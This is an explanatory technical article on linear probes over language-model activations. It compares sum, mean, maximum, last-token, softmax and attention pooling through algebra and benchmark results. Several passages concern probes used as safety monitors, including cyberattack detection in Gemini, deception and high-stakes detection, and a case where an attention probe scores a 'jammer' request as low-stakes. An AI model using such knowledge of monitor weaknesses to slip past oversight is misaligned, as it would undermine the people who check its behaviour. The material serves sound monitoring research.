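# Linear probes on pooled and per-token activations: what each can detect in a language model

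## Probes, tokens and the ways to combine them

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. Probes began as a research tool, and companies now also use them as monitors. Google DeepMind, for example, runs them on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

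A language model produces a separate activation for every token of a text, but the question is often about the whole text, such as whether a request is dangerous or an answer is true. A probe can either classify each token's activation separately or classify a combination of them, and this choice affects what it can detect.

### From a text to a table of numbers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. Both blocks add their output to a running total. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation as this total, which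 is the token's embedding plus the output of every block up to the chosen layer.

At any one layer, a text of n tokens gives a table with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in an activation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a d of 8,192, so a message of 100 tokens gives 819,200 numbers at a single layer. The number of rows varies with the length of the text, but a linear classifier needs an input of fixed size, so it needs some rule for handling the rows.

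### What the probe computes

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b, or w·x + b for short.

The result s is the score. Logistic regression, the usual way to find the weights, converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the true labels of the training examples as probable as possible. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Either way, w is a direction in d-dimensional space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

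With 8,192 weights and a few hundred examples, some direction will separate almost any training set perfectly, even one with random labels. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge a probe only on examples it did not train on. They usually measure its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain AUROC as the share of bets won by drawing one positive and one negative example at random and betting that the positive one has the higher score. If two positive texts score 4 and 1 and two negative texts score 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no cut-off between "yes" and "no", but a high value does not guarantee that any particular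 cut-off will work on new data.

When examples are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into several folds (five is common), train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way. If pieces of one text end up in both the training and test folds, information leaks from test to training and makes the score misleading.

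### What a good score shows about the model

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked with image classifiers. In a network called ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input mislabelled 99% of the validation images, and a probe on the last block mislabelled 31%. Yet no layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked. What improves along the way is the format. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of the same image as computer code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would get anyone to run in time. (Pooling came up even here: on ResNet-50 they pooled the features over the positions in the image, because the full set was too large to probe.)

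A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read off the property. It does not show that the model uses the property, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this among the method's main limitations. The probe learns in a separate step after the model is trained, and the model's task plays no part in that step. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so that it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

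One way to test whether a model uses a direction is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment with those that best steer them. The directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe's success at detecting a concept is evidence that the concept can be read from the activations, but rather weak evidence that the probe's direction drives the output.

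A failed probe is ambiguous too. The information may be absent, it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can pick out, or the probe may have been applied to the wrong tokens.

### Causal masking: why the rows differ

Most language models use causal masking, so attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the activation at the final position can therefore reflect the whole text, while an activation in the middle can reflect only the text up to that point.

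In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) give the example of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The activations over the first three words are identical, so no probe, linear or otherwise, can use them to distinguish the sentences. If one sentence is labelled "complaint" and the other is not, a per-token probe receives the same activations twice with opposite labels.

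The same problem arises with ambiguous sentences. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) mentions garden-path sentences, whose correct reading depends on words that come late. In "The old man the boat", the activation at "man" is computed without the later words that show "man" is a verb.

The first token is usually a marker that opens every text, and its activation is the same whatever follows, so a probe that reads only this token should do no better than chance. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, and its first-token probes reached an average AUROC of 0.5018, where chance is 0.5.

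*Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to select training examples for language models, uses the last token's activation because it can draw on all the preceding text. But that activation doesn't necessarily hold all the information in the text. The model uses it to help predict the next token, and a summary of the text is at best a by-product. When Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each sentence in a sentence-similarity test, the last-token method, which had been accurate, did poorly. They compared vectors directly and trained no probe, so a probe might cope better with such noise.

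### The pooling rules

McKenzie and colleagues define six rules for turning a table of activations into one score. The table below lists these six and the sum, which they don't include and few experiments test. It omits the constant b, and sₜ stands for w·xₜ, the score of token t.

The last column applies each rule to a toy text of four tokens whose activations are (1, 1), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The probe's weights are w = (2, −1), so the tokens score 1, −2, 6 and −1.

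| Rule | Score of the text | Toy text |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | 4 |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | 1 |
| Last token | sₙ | −1 |
| Maximum | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ | 6 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average over any T neighbouring tokens | 2.5 (T = 2) |
| Softmax | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with aₜ proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) | 3.1 (φ = 5) |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, with aₜ proportional to exp(q·xₜ) | depends on q |

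For the sum and the mean, it makes no difference whether the scoring or the combining comes first. Adding the four activations gives (4, 4), and the probe scores that vector 2×4 − 4 = 4, the same as the sum of the four token scores. Dividing by four gives the vector (1, 1) and the score 1. (The sum therefore grows with the length of a text, and the mean dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry.)

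With the maximum, the order of scoring and pooling matters. Scoring each token first and keeping the highest score, a form of score pooling, gives 6. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) use "max pooling" to mean taking the largest value in each column of the table before applying a probe. This produces a single vector for a pooled probe. For the toy text, the vector is (3, 2), which belongs to none of the four tokens, and its score is 4. Two experiments that report results for "max pooling" may therefore have computed different things.

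The next two rules in the table are compromises between the mean and the maximum. A rolling mean requires several high-scoring tokens in a row, so a single outlier cannot decide the outcome; McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. The softmax rule is a weighted average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight (the weights aₜ add up to 1). The temperature φ sets how much more. A small φ brings the result close to the maximum, and a very large one brings it close to the mean.

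An attention probe learns a second direction, q, used only to set the tokens' weights, so a token can get a large weight without a high score. McKenzie and colleagues show a request in which "jammer" gets a high score for danger, but most of the weight goes to the harmless words "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the request as low-stakes. EleutherAI, a research group, uses a version with several q directions and a learned preference for early or late positions. If the preference for late positions becomes extreme, the attention probe becomes a last-token probe.

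### Three choices that one name hides

A label like "mean probe" or "max probe" conflates three decisions: which rows the probe trains on, which tokens it scores in a new text, and how it combines those scores.

A per-token probe is trained on individual tokens, each a separate example, while a pooled probe is trained on one averaged vector per text. A probe can also be trained on only the final activation of each text. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) trains two classifiers of the same type on the same texts. The first receives an averaged vector of 2,560 numbers for each text and predicts the nationality of the persona behind it. The second receives individual tokens, and its scores are used to find the words that carry the strongest signal. McKenzie and colleagues instead apply the pooling rule to all of a text's tokens during training, so that the weights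 adapt to the rule. If the rule takes the maximum, only the highest-scoring token in each text influences the weights at each step.

The choice of which tokens to read depends partly on which ones would give away the label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call the selected tokens the detection mask. In their deception data, an opening instruction tells the model to be honest or deceptive, so a probe that read the instruction would pick up the label from it. Their mask covers only the reply, which is 7 of 56 tokens in the example they print. For high-stakes requests, they dropped the chat template's formatting tokens, which were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens. Choices vary in other work, and *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) lists the last token of the prompt, the last token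 of the response and the average over the response as the most common.

The combining rule can differ between training and use. Kramár and colleagues describe a probe that is trained with the mean. On a new text, it computes a moving average of the token scores, giving each new token half the weight, and outputs the highest value the average reaches.

Mixing these choices can also make a probe perform worse. Sadeghi and Becker took a direction computed from last tokens only, applied it to every token and kept the maximum score. AUROC fell by between 0.04 and 0.10 in all six of their comparisons (two concepts in three models). As they point out, this doesn't show that taking the maximum or scoring token by token is at fault, because they never computed a direction from all the tokens. Activations in the middle of a text have a different average and spread from those at the end, so a direction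 that suits the end may not suit the middle.

### Labels for tokens and labels for texts

Some labels apply to single tokens, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether it names a place. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) notes that the second can depend on context, as with "Jordan" in "traveled to Jordan". Per-token training is the natural choice for such labels, since averaging over a sentence would blend its nouns with its verbs. However, causal masking prevents a token's activation from reflecting later words, such as "scored twice" in "Jordan scored twice", which make clear that Jordan is a person.

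Other labels, such as whether a review is favourable, belong to the whole text. A per-token probe can train on these only if every token inherits the label of its text. In a favourable review that reads "The service was slow, but I would go back tomorrow", both "slow" and "The" then count as positive examples. The probe can still learn, because words like "the" appear about equally often under both labels and push the weights in no particular direction. However, much of its training data is uninformative about the label. The training set also looks far larger than it is, because a thousand tokens from ten reviews provide only ten independent labels.

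Many labels fall in between and belong to a phrase. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) deals with names, dates and other details that a model has made up. The training data mark each invented detail as a span of tokens. The probe gives every token a probability, and a detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Copying the label to every token in the span causes problems even here, because the span is often longer than the actual error. In the invented date "14 March 1962", for example, the day and month may be right and only the year wrong.

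## What the algebra says about sums, means and single tokens

### Scoring before or after adding

The toy text had the same summed score whether the scoring or the adding came first. This holds for any activations x₁, …, xₙ and any direction w, because a linear probe only multiplies and adds:

w·(x₁ + … + xₙ) = w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ.

Dividing both sides by n gives the same identity for the mean.

The constant b is a small exception. Adding up n token scores that each include b adds n·b to the total, while a probe on the summed activations adds b once. If b is −1, adding up the token scores lowers the total by 50 for a 50-token text and by 200 for a 200-token text. With means, b is included once whether we average the token scores or apply the probe to the mean activation.

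If all texts have n tokens, the sum is n times the mean. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so for a given w, sum pooling and mean pooling rank the texts identically and have the same AUROC.

Training can still produce two different probes, because of the penalty on large weights. With 100 tokens per text, the summed vectors are 100 times as large as the averaged ones, so a probe on sums needs weights only a hundredth as large to give the same scores. The usual penalty is proportional to the squared length of w, so it is 10,000 times smaller for the sum. The same penalty setting therefore restrains a mean-pooled probe much more than a sum-pooled one. Multiplying the setting by n² for the sum removes this difference, as does dividing each column of the pooled data by its standard deviation across texts. If sum and mean perform differently on texts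 of equal length, the cause is the penalty or the training procedure, since the two vectors hold the same information.

### Texts of different lengths

When text lengths vary, the sum is no longer a fixed multiple of the mean. Activations usually have a nonzero average, m, and each activation is m plus a deviation. The sum over a text of n tokens therefore contains n copies of m, which adds n times w·m to the score and makes the score depend on the text's length.

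Take two sets of texts, one with 50 tokens each and one with 200, that differ in nothing but length. Suppose that w·m is 0.1 and that token scores vary around it independently with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of both sets follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where the gap is the difference between the two average scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The summed scores average 5 for the short texts and 20 for the long ones, with standard deviations of √50 ≈ 7.1 and √200 ≈ 14.1. The gap of 15 divided by √250 is 0.95, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 for telling long texts from short ones. An offset of 0.5 per token instead of 0.1 would bring it to almost exactly 1. With the mean, both sets average 0.1 and the AUROC is 0.5.

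This matters most if length correlates with the label. If deceptive replies in a dataset happen to be longer than honest ones, a sum-pooled probe can separate them without using anything related to deception. If length is unrelated to the label, the offset adds variation that can hide the signal. Suppose that tokens score 1 on average in negative texts and 1.2 in positive texts. A positive text of 50 tokens then has a sum of about 60, and a negative text of 200 tokens has a sum of about 200, so the negative text scores higher. The means, 1.2 and 1, are in the right order. Training may find a direction for which w·m is zero, but only if such a direction also separates the classes.

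Subtracting m from every activation before adding removes the offset. Standard feature scaling doesn't remove it, because it subtracts the same average from every sum after the activations are added. If half the texts have 50 tokens and half have 200, the average sum contains 125 copies of m. Subtracting it leaves −75 copies in the short texts and +75 in the long ones, so the gap between them is still 150 copies.

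Even with m removed, the spread of the sums grows with √n, so long texts tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

### Very large activations at the first token

The mean also has a length problem, which comes from the first token. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few channels (fixed positions in the activation vector). Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied these in seven Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position, and in every model over 98% of tokens produced massive activations there. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

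The cause is causal masking. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This turns the activation towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies strongly. The large values then stay in the running total until a late block cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block adds them and the 62nd removes them, so they are present in nearly all the layers a researcher might probe. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they appear once a token's entry in a single channel of the early feed-forward block's input is extreme enough.

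A fixed opening marker has the same activation in every text. In a sum, it therefore adds the same vector each time, and the constant b can absorb it. In a mean, it adds that vector divided by n. Suppose that the first token has the value 2,000 in one channel, where other tokens have values around 1. The token contributes 40 to that channel's mean in a text of 50 tokens and 10 in a text of 200. The rest of the text changes the mean by far less than this gap of 30, so the channel reveals the length almost exactly. (The figure of 2,000 is realistic: a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch reached 3,818.)

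A penalty on large weights offers little protection, because a weight of 0.1 on this channel is enough to move the score by 3. Scaling the columns shrinks the channel's values to an ordinary size, but the channel still encodes length. With score pooling by maximum, however, a weight of only 0.01 on the channel gives the first token a score of about 20 in every text. If no other token scores that high, every text gets the same maximum and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

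The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. This may not be enough, since Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can have massive activations too. The sum then depends partly on how many of these tokens the text contains, and the mean on how frequent they are. The problem also depends on the model's design. In one of their variants, an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 without making the model's predictions worse.

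### Training on tokens and training on averages

A per-token probe with averaged scores computes the same kind of function as a mean-pooled probe, because averaging a linear probe's scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged activation. Both probes apply a single direction w to the averaged activation, but training chooses w differently for each.

Suppose that all texts have n tokens. An activation is then the sum of three parts: the average of its class, a deviation shared by all tokens of its text, and a deviation of its own. Let B be the covariance of the shared part and W the covariance of the tokens' own part. (A covariance is a table that records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.) If the tokens' own deviations are independent of one another, training on token rows and training on averaged rows compare as follows:

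| Training rows | Difference between class averages | Covariance within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | δ | B + W |
| Means of n tokens | δ | B + W/n |

A probe whose direction is the difference between the class averages gets the same w from both. Logistic regression usually does not, because its direction also depends on the noise. If activations are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes and data are plentiful, its direction is δ multiplied by the inverse of the covariance. When the entries vary independently, this means dividing each entry's difference by that entry's variance.

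In a simple example, activations have two entries, each 1 higher on average in the positive class, and each text has 100 tokens. The first entry has a variance of 1 between texts and 1 within them. The second has a variance of 0.1 between texts and 10 within them. For a probe trained on single tokens, the total variances are 2 and 10.1, so the probe relies mostly on the first entry. For a probe trained on means, they are 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the probe relies mostly on the second entry, because averaging removes most of its noise.

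| Trained on | Weights | AUROC on single tokens | AUROC on means of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Means | 0.99 and 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Each probe does best on the kind of row it trained on. A per-token probe with averaged scores can therefore perform much worse than a mean-pooled probe on the same texts, even though the text-level signal is fully available to both. Similarly, a direction learned from averaged rows may be poor at highlighting individual words.

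A set of token rows also weights each text by its length, so a text of 200 tokens counts four times as much as a text of 50. In a set of averaged rows, both count equally. If the long texts are unusual in some way, even the difference between class averages will differ between the two sets.

### A few strong tokens or many weak ones

Averaging reduces noise, but it also reduces any signal that is not present in every token. Which effect is larger depends on how the signal is spread over the text. If the scores of 100 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1.

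In the first case, positive texts contain one token whose score is 5 higher than it would otherwise be. This raises the mean by 5/100 = 0.05, which is half the mean's standard deviation, and gives an AUROC of about 0.64. The maximum does much better because the highest of 100 ordinary scores is usually around 2.5, and the special token, at around 5, nearly always exceeds it.

In the second case, every token in a positive text scores 0.2 higher. A single token chosen at random is weak evidence, with an AUROC of only 0.56. The mean, however, rises by 0.2, which is two of its standard deviations. The maximum also rises by 0.2, but it varies by about 0.43 from text to text, so the increase is hard to detect.

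| Signal in 100 tokens | AUROC of the mean (or sum) | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on one token | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 on every token | 0.92 | 0.63 |

If k of n tokens each carry a signal of size θ, taking the mean separates the class averages by kθ/√n standard deviations. The sum gives the same separation because it multiplies both the signal and the noise in the mean by n. Dilution gets worse as texts get longer. When one token in 1,000 carries a signal of size 5, the AUROC of the mean falls to 0.54, while that of the maximum stays above 0.95.

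Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, proved a more general version. In their model, every token is a vector of random noise, and each positive text has a fixed signal vector of strength θ added to R of its L tokens, at positions that change from text to text. In very long texts, the performance of the best linear classifier on averaged tokens depends on θR/√L. If this ratio goes to zero, the classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class, and if it grows without limit, the classifier makes no errors. Joining all the activations end to end into one long vector, instead of averaging them, doesn't help, because the classifier's weights are fixed while the signal's positions change from text to text.

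A classifier that weights the tokens by softmax attention works with a much weaker signal. With a fixed number of signal tokens, it can become perfect once θ exceeds √(2 log L), which is about 3 for L = 100 and about 4.3 for L = 10,000. Over the same range, √L rises from 10 to 100. The threshold is roughly the size of the largest of L random noise values, so the signal only has to stand out from the noisiest token.

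The softmax is essential here. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed a version in which each token gets a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on its own score. That version needed a signal of order √L, like the plain average. A softmax divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so a token with a very high score can receive nearly all of it. Without that fixed total, the many noise tokens together keep enough weight to obscure the signal.

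These results assume the best possible weights, but a real probe has to learn its weights from data, and dilution also makes that harder. In the same model, after one training step from zero, the alignment between the learned direction and the true signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. A mean-pooled probe on long texts with sparse signals therefore measures a weaker signal along a less accurate direction.

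### Noise that tokens share

The arithmetic above assumes that the noise in one token is independent of the noise in the others. In a real text this is unlikely, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, and attention copies information between them. If any two tokens' noise has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

times the variance of a single token. As n grows, this approaches ρ rather than zero.

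With ρ = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the variance of the mean is 0.109 instead of 0.01. This lowers the AUROC of the mean from 0.92 to 0.67 for the signal of 0.2 on every token, and from 0.64 to 0.54 for the signal of 5 on a single token. Averaging the 100 correlated tokens reduces noise only as much as averaging about 9 independent ones, and no text could exceed the equivalent of 1/ρ = 10. Longer texts would therefore hardly help detect the signal on every token, since even infinitely many tokens would give an AUROC of 0.67.

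This shared noise is the between-text covariance B from the earlier comparison, and averaging over a text cannot reduce it. It may be strong along one direction and weak along another, and training on averaged rows favours directions where it is weak. Because the correlation varies with direction, so does the limit on the gain from averaging, and a researcher cannot predict that gain from the token count alone.

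### What an average leaves out

Averaging a text's activations discards their order, which token contributed what, and how much the activations vary within the text. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes this loss with the data processing inequality, which implies that nothing computed from the average can hold more information about a label than the full sequence of activations does.

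The same paper concludes that mean pooling cannot distinguish two passages that use function words such as "of" and "but" equally often but in a different order. This is true if each word always has the same vector. In a language model, a word's activation also depends on its context, so reordering the words usually changes the activations and may change their average. Averaging discards the order of the activations but may keep some of the information about word order that they contain.

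The loss of variation is easier to demonstrate. Let one text have two tokens with activations v and −v, and let another have two tokens whose activations are both zero. Both averages are zero, so no linear probe on the average can tell the texts apart, whatever its direction. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) studies this kind of collapse. It calls the mean a first-order statistic of the tokens and their covariance a second-order statistic, the lowest-order one that the mean doesn't retain. (A researcher can supply this covariance to a probe as an additional input.)

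A per-token probe does not solve the problem if we average its scores. If v scores 4, the tokens of the first text score 4 and −4 and those of the second score 0 and 0, so both texts average 0. Training on tokens may change w, but the two averages are equal for every w.

A nonlinear step between scoring and combining can recover the difference. The maximum score is 4 for the first text and 0 for the second, and the average of the squared scores is 16 for the first and 0 for the second. Even converting scores to probabilities before averaging is enough in most cases. With b = −4, the tokens of the first text have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0003, which average to 0.25, while both tokens of the second have a probability of 0.02. So "averaging the outputs of a per-token probe" can mean averaging the raw scores, which is equivalent to a pooled probe, or averaging the probabilities, which is not.

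### Sums, means and maxima as functions of sets

Mathematical results on sets are sometimes the basis for a stronger claim about sums: that adding up vectors need not lose anything. The best known comes from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*. They proved that any function of a set that ignores the order of its elements can take the form

ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)),

provided that the elements come from a countable collection, meaning one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here φ transforms each element before the addition, and ρ processes the total afterwards.

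For example, let φ turn each score s into the three numbers 1, s and s². The totals are (2, 0, 32) for the text with scores (4, −4) and (2, 0, 0) for the text with scores (0, 0). From these, ρ can compute the variance as the third number divided by the first, minus the square of the average score. The sum retains information about the variation because φ squares the scores before they are added.

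A linear probe on summed activations has no such φ, and its ρ is a weighted sum, so the theorem does not show that sum pooling preserves all the information a probe might need. The language model's layers are nonlinear, so some of its channels may behave like a useful φ, but training didn't select them for this purpose.

The proof for countable collections encodes a whole set in the digits of a single number. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, pointed out that this requires a discontinuous φ, which a neural network cannot represent. If φ and ρ must be continuous and the elements are real numbers, the summed vector needs at least M entries to represent every order-independent function of M elements. Even a function as simple as the maximum of M numbers requires that many.

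*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compares the sum, mean and maximum on multisets, sets that can contain the same element several times. With a suitable φ applied to each element first, the sum can identify the whole multiset. The mean can identify only the proportions of the elements, so it cannot distinguish {a, b} from {a, a, b, b}. The maximum can identify only which elements occur, so it cannot distinguish {a, b} from {a, b, b}.

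This ranking doesn't hold without a suitable φ. For example, the multisets {1, 3} and {2, 2} have the same sum but different maxima, and {1, 3} and {4} have the same sum but different means. *Breaking the Expressive Bottlenecks of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which deals with networks that process graphs, calls the three rules incomparable because it compares the bare operations. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) compares whole networks with nonlinear steps around these operations, and ranks sum above mean and mean above maximum for networks that may differ from one graph size to the next. A linear probe is closer to the bare operations. Adding a single simple nonlinearity doesn't always help either. Xu and colleagues proved that some different multisets give equal sums after any linear map followed by setting negative values to zero. This happens with {1,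 3} and {2, 2}, since a positive weight gives equal totals and a negative weight gives zero for both.

In one of their experiments, on 2,000 graphs of Reddit discussions, every node had the same features, so only the pattern of connections could reveal the type of discussion. Networks that averaged over each node's neighbours reached 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, while networks that summed over them reached 92.4%. The average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, but their sum depends on the number. The two kinds of network differed only in how they combined neighbours. Both used the mean to combine all the nodes of a graph, which is the step that resembles pooling over a text, because the mean gave better test results on the social-network data.

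Xu and colleagues add that when features are diverse and rarely repeat, the mean is as powerful as the sum. Activations inside a language model fit this description quite well, since they vary with context and two texts are unlikely to have exactly the same ones in the same proportions. In that setting, the sum mainly adds a count. This is useful if the label is itself a total, such as the number of errors in a text, but is more likely to be a distraction if the label doesn't depend on the text's length.

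### A theorem about sensitivity

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derived a theorem about pooling in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It appears to show large differences between the rules. They call a model (ε, σ, γ)-expressive if two inputs that differ by at most ε have a probability of at most γ of producing pooled outputs more than σ apart. For a transformer with one attention block, they obtained

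γ = (ε/σ) × C × factor,

where C depends on the model's weights, the number of tokens n and the size of the activations d, and is the same for all pooling rules. Only the factor differs:

| Pooling rule | Factor | Value for n = 100 and d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/√n | 0.1 |
| Sum | √n | 10 |
| Last token | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum of each column | √min(n, d) | 10 |

The first three factors come from a short calculation. Taking the mean, the sum or the last token multiplies the table of activations by a row of n numbers, and the length of that row limits how much a change in the table can change the pooled vector. The row for the mean has entries that are all 1/n, so its length is 1/√n. The row for the sum is all ones and has length √n. The row for the last token has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 1.

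Ennadir and colleagues interpret the result as a guide to choosing a pooling rule. In their reading, the mean suits tasks that depend on the whole input because it smooths out small differences, and the sum suits tasks that depend on local detail because it amplifies them. But the theorem only limits how often similar inputs can produce very different outputs, and doesn't guarantee that inputs with different labels will produce different outputs. A model that gives the same vector for every input would satisfy the definition with γ = 0, so the theorem is better understood as a bound on sensitivity than as a measure of what a pooled vector can express.

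For a linear probe, the sum and the mean differ little. In a text of n tokens, the sum is n times the mean, and their factors, √n and 1/√n, differ by the same ratio. The theorem measures distances in fixed units, so this ratio reflects only a change of scale. If all texts have the same length, a probe on sums can reproduce every score of a probe on means by using its weights divided by n. The bound also does not account for noise. In the earlier example with a signal of 0.2 on every token, the sum rises by 20 rather than 0.2, but its standard deviation is also 100 times larger, at 10 rather than 0.1.

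As with dilution, how much a mean smooths away a change depends on how the change is distributed across tokens, so the bound also doesn't show that a mean is insensitive to every small change. Suppose that one token out of 100 changes by 5, or that all 100 tokens change by 0.5 in the same direction. By the measure in the theorem, both changes to the table have size 5, because 0.5 × √100 = 5. The pooling factor of 0.1 therefore limits the change in the mean to 0.5 in both cases. The spread-out change moves the mean by the full 0.5, while the single-token change moves it by only 0.05.

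The paper's experiments are consistent with the same explanation. When Ennadir and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, the sum-pooled outputs moved much further than the mean-pooled ones, as they must if one vector is n times the other. In their benchmarks, no rule won on every task, but the sum beat the mean on several time-series datasets. They attribute this to the sum's larger vectors, which produce stronger gradients and so faster learning at a fixed training setting. A higher learning rate might give the mean the same advantage.

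Ennadir and colleagues attacked an image classifier by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that should increase its error. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 10.92% of the time with sum pooling and 18.94% with mean pooling. On a simple reading of the theorem, the sum should have been easier to fool because it is more sensitive. A stronger attack raised the figure for the mean to 28.16% but left the sum at exactly 10.92%. The unchanged figure suggests that the very large scores under sum pooling left the attack without a usable gradient, not that sum pooling made the classifier robust.

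## Benchmarks that compare pooling rules on the same data

The algebra predicts which pooling rule should work for a given spread of the signal across tokens, but not how the signal is spread in real texts. Several groups have compared pooling rules while keeping the model and dataset fixed. These benchmarks show which rule predicts a label best under a particular training procedure. They don't show where in a text the model stores the information, because attention copies information between tokens, and a probe on the mean can succeed whether the signal comes from one strong token or a hundred weak ones.

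### Why sums trail means

Ennadir and colleagues, who proved the sensitivity theorem, also ran the main direct test of sum pooling. They froze each language model, pooled the activations from its last layer and trained a new linear layer on the pooled vectors. The table shows their results for Llama3-8B on five tasks: sorting bank customers' questions by what the customer wants, classifying tweets, rating how similar two sentences are, choosing the right ending for a short passage, and predicting the next token of a story.

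| Rule | Bank questions (accuracy, %) | Tweets (accuracy, %) | Similarity (rank correlation) | Endings (F1) | Next token (in top ten, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 45.1 | 60.4 | 0.017 | 0.678 | 90.6 |
| Mean | 87.6 | 67.3 | 0.624 | 0.734 | 56.0 |
| Sum | 83.0 | 64.2 | 0.626 | 0.734 | 42.7 |
| Maximum of each column | 75.3 | 64.8 | 0.487 | 0.682 | 32.2 |
| Learned weight per position | 88.9 | 67.5 | 0.673 | 0.763 | 87.4 |
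| Attention | 51.1 | 55.9 | 0.496 | 0.459 | 11.1 |

The sum trails the mean on bank questions, tweets and next tokens, but ties with it on similarity and endings. The other five models in the main comparison show the same pattern. Across all six, the sum is 1.3 to 4.6 points behind on bank questions and 3.1 to 9.3 points behind on tweets. (A larger model, Mistral 3.1 with 24 billion parameters, is an exception. On bank questions its sum scored 87.6% and its mean 87.4%.)

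The gap between mean and sum pooling is puzzling at first. The classifier picks the class c with the highest score w_c·x + b_c, and switching from the mean to the sum multiplies every w_c·x for a text by its number of tokens, n. Without the constants b_c, the same weights would therefore pick the same class for every text under both rules. Accuracy would then be the same even if the texts differ in length, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, doesn't compare scores between texts.

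The constants matter because they have less effect in a sum, and the least effect in the longest texts. But if some direction has roughly the same value in every token, weights along that direction can replace the constants. With thousands of entries in each activation, such a direction may well exist. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from training rather than from information lost in the sum.

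The ties on similarity and endings support this. For both tasks, Ennadir and colleagues passed each pooled vector through a linear map and compared the results by cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. The sum is n times the mean, so the two point in the same direction. If the map has no constant term, they give the same cosines for the same weights, and training proceeds identically. Across the six models, sum and mean never differ by more than 0.002 on these tasks, and the gap appears only when the size of the pooled vector can matter.

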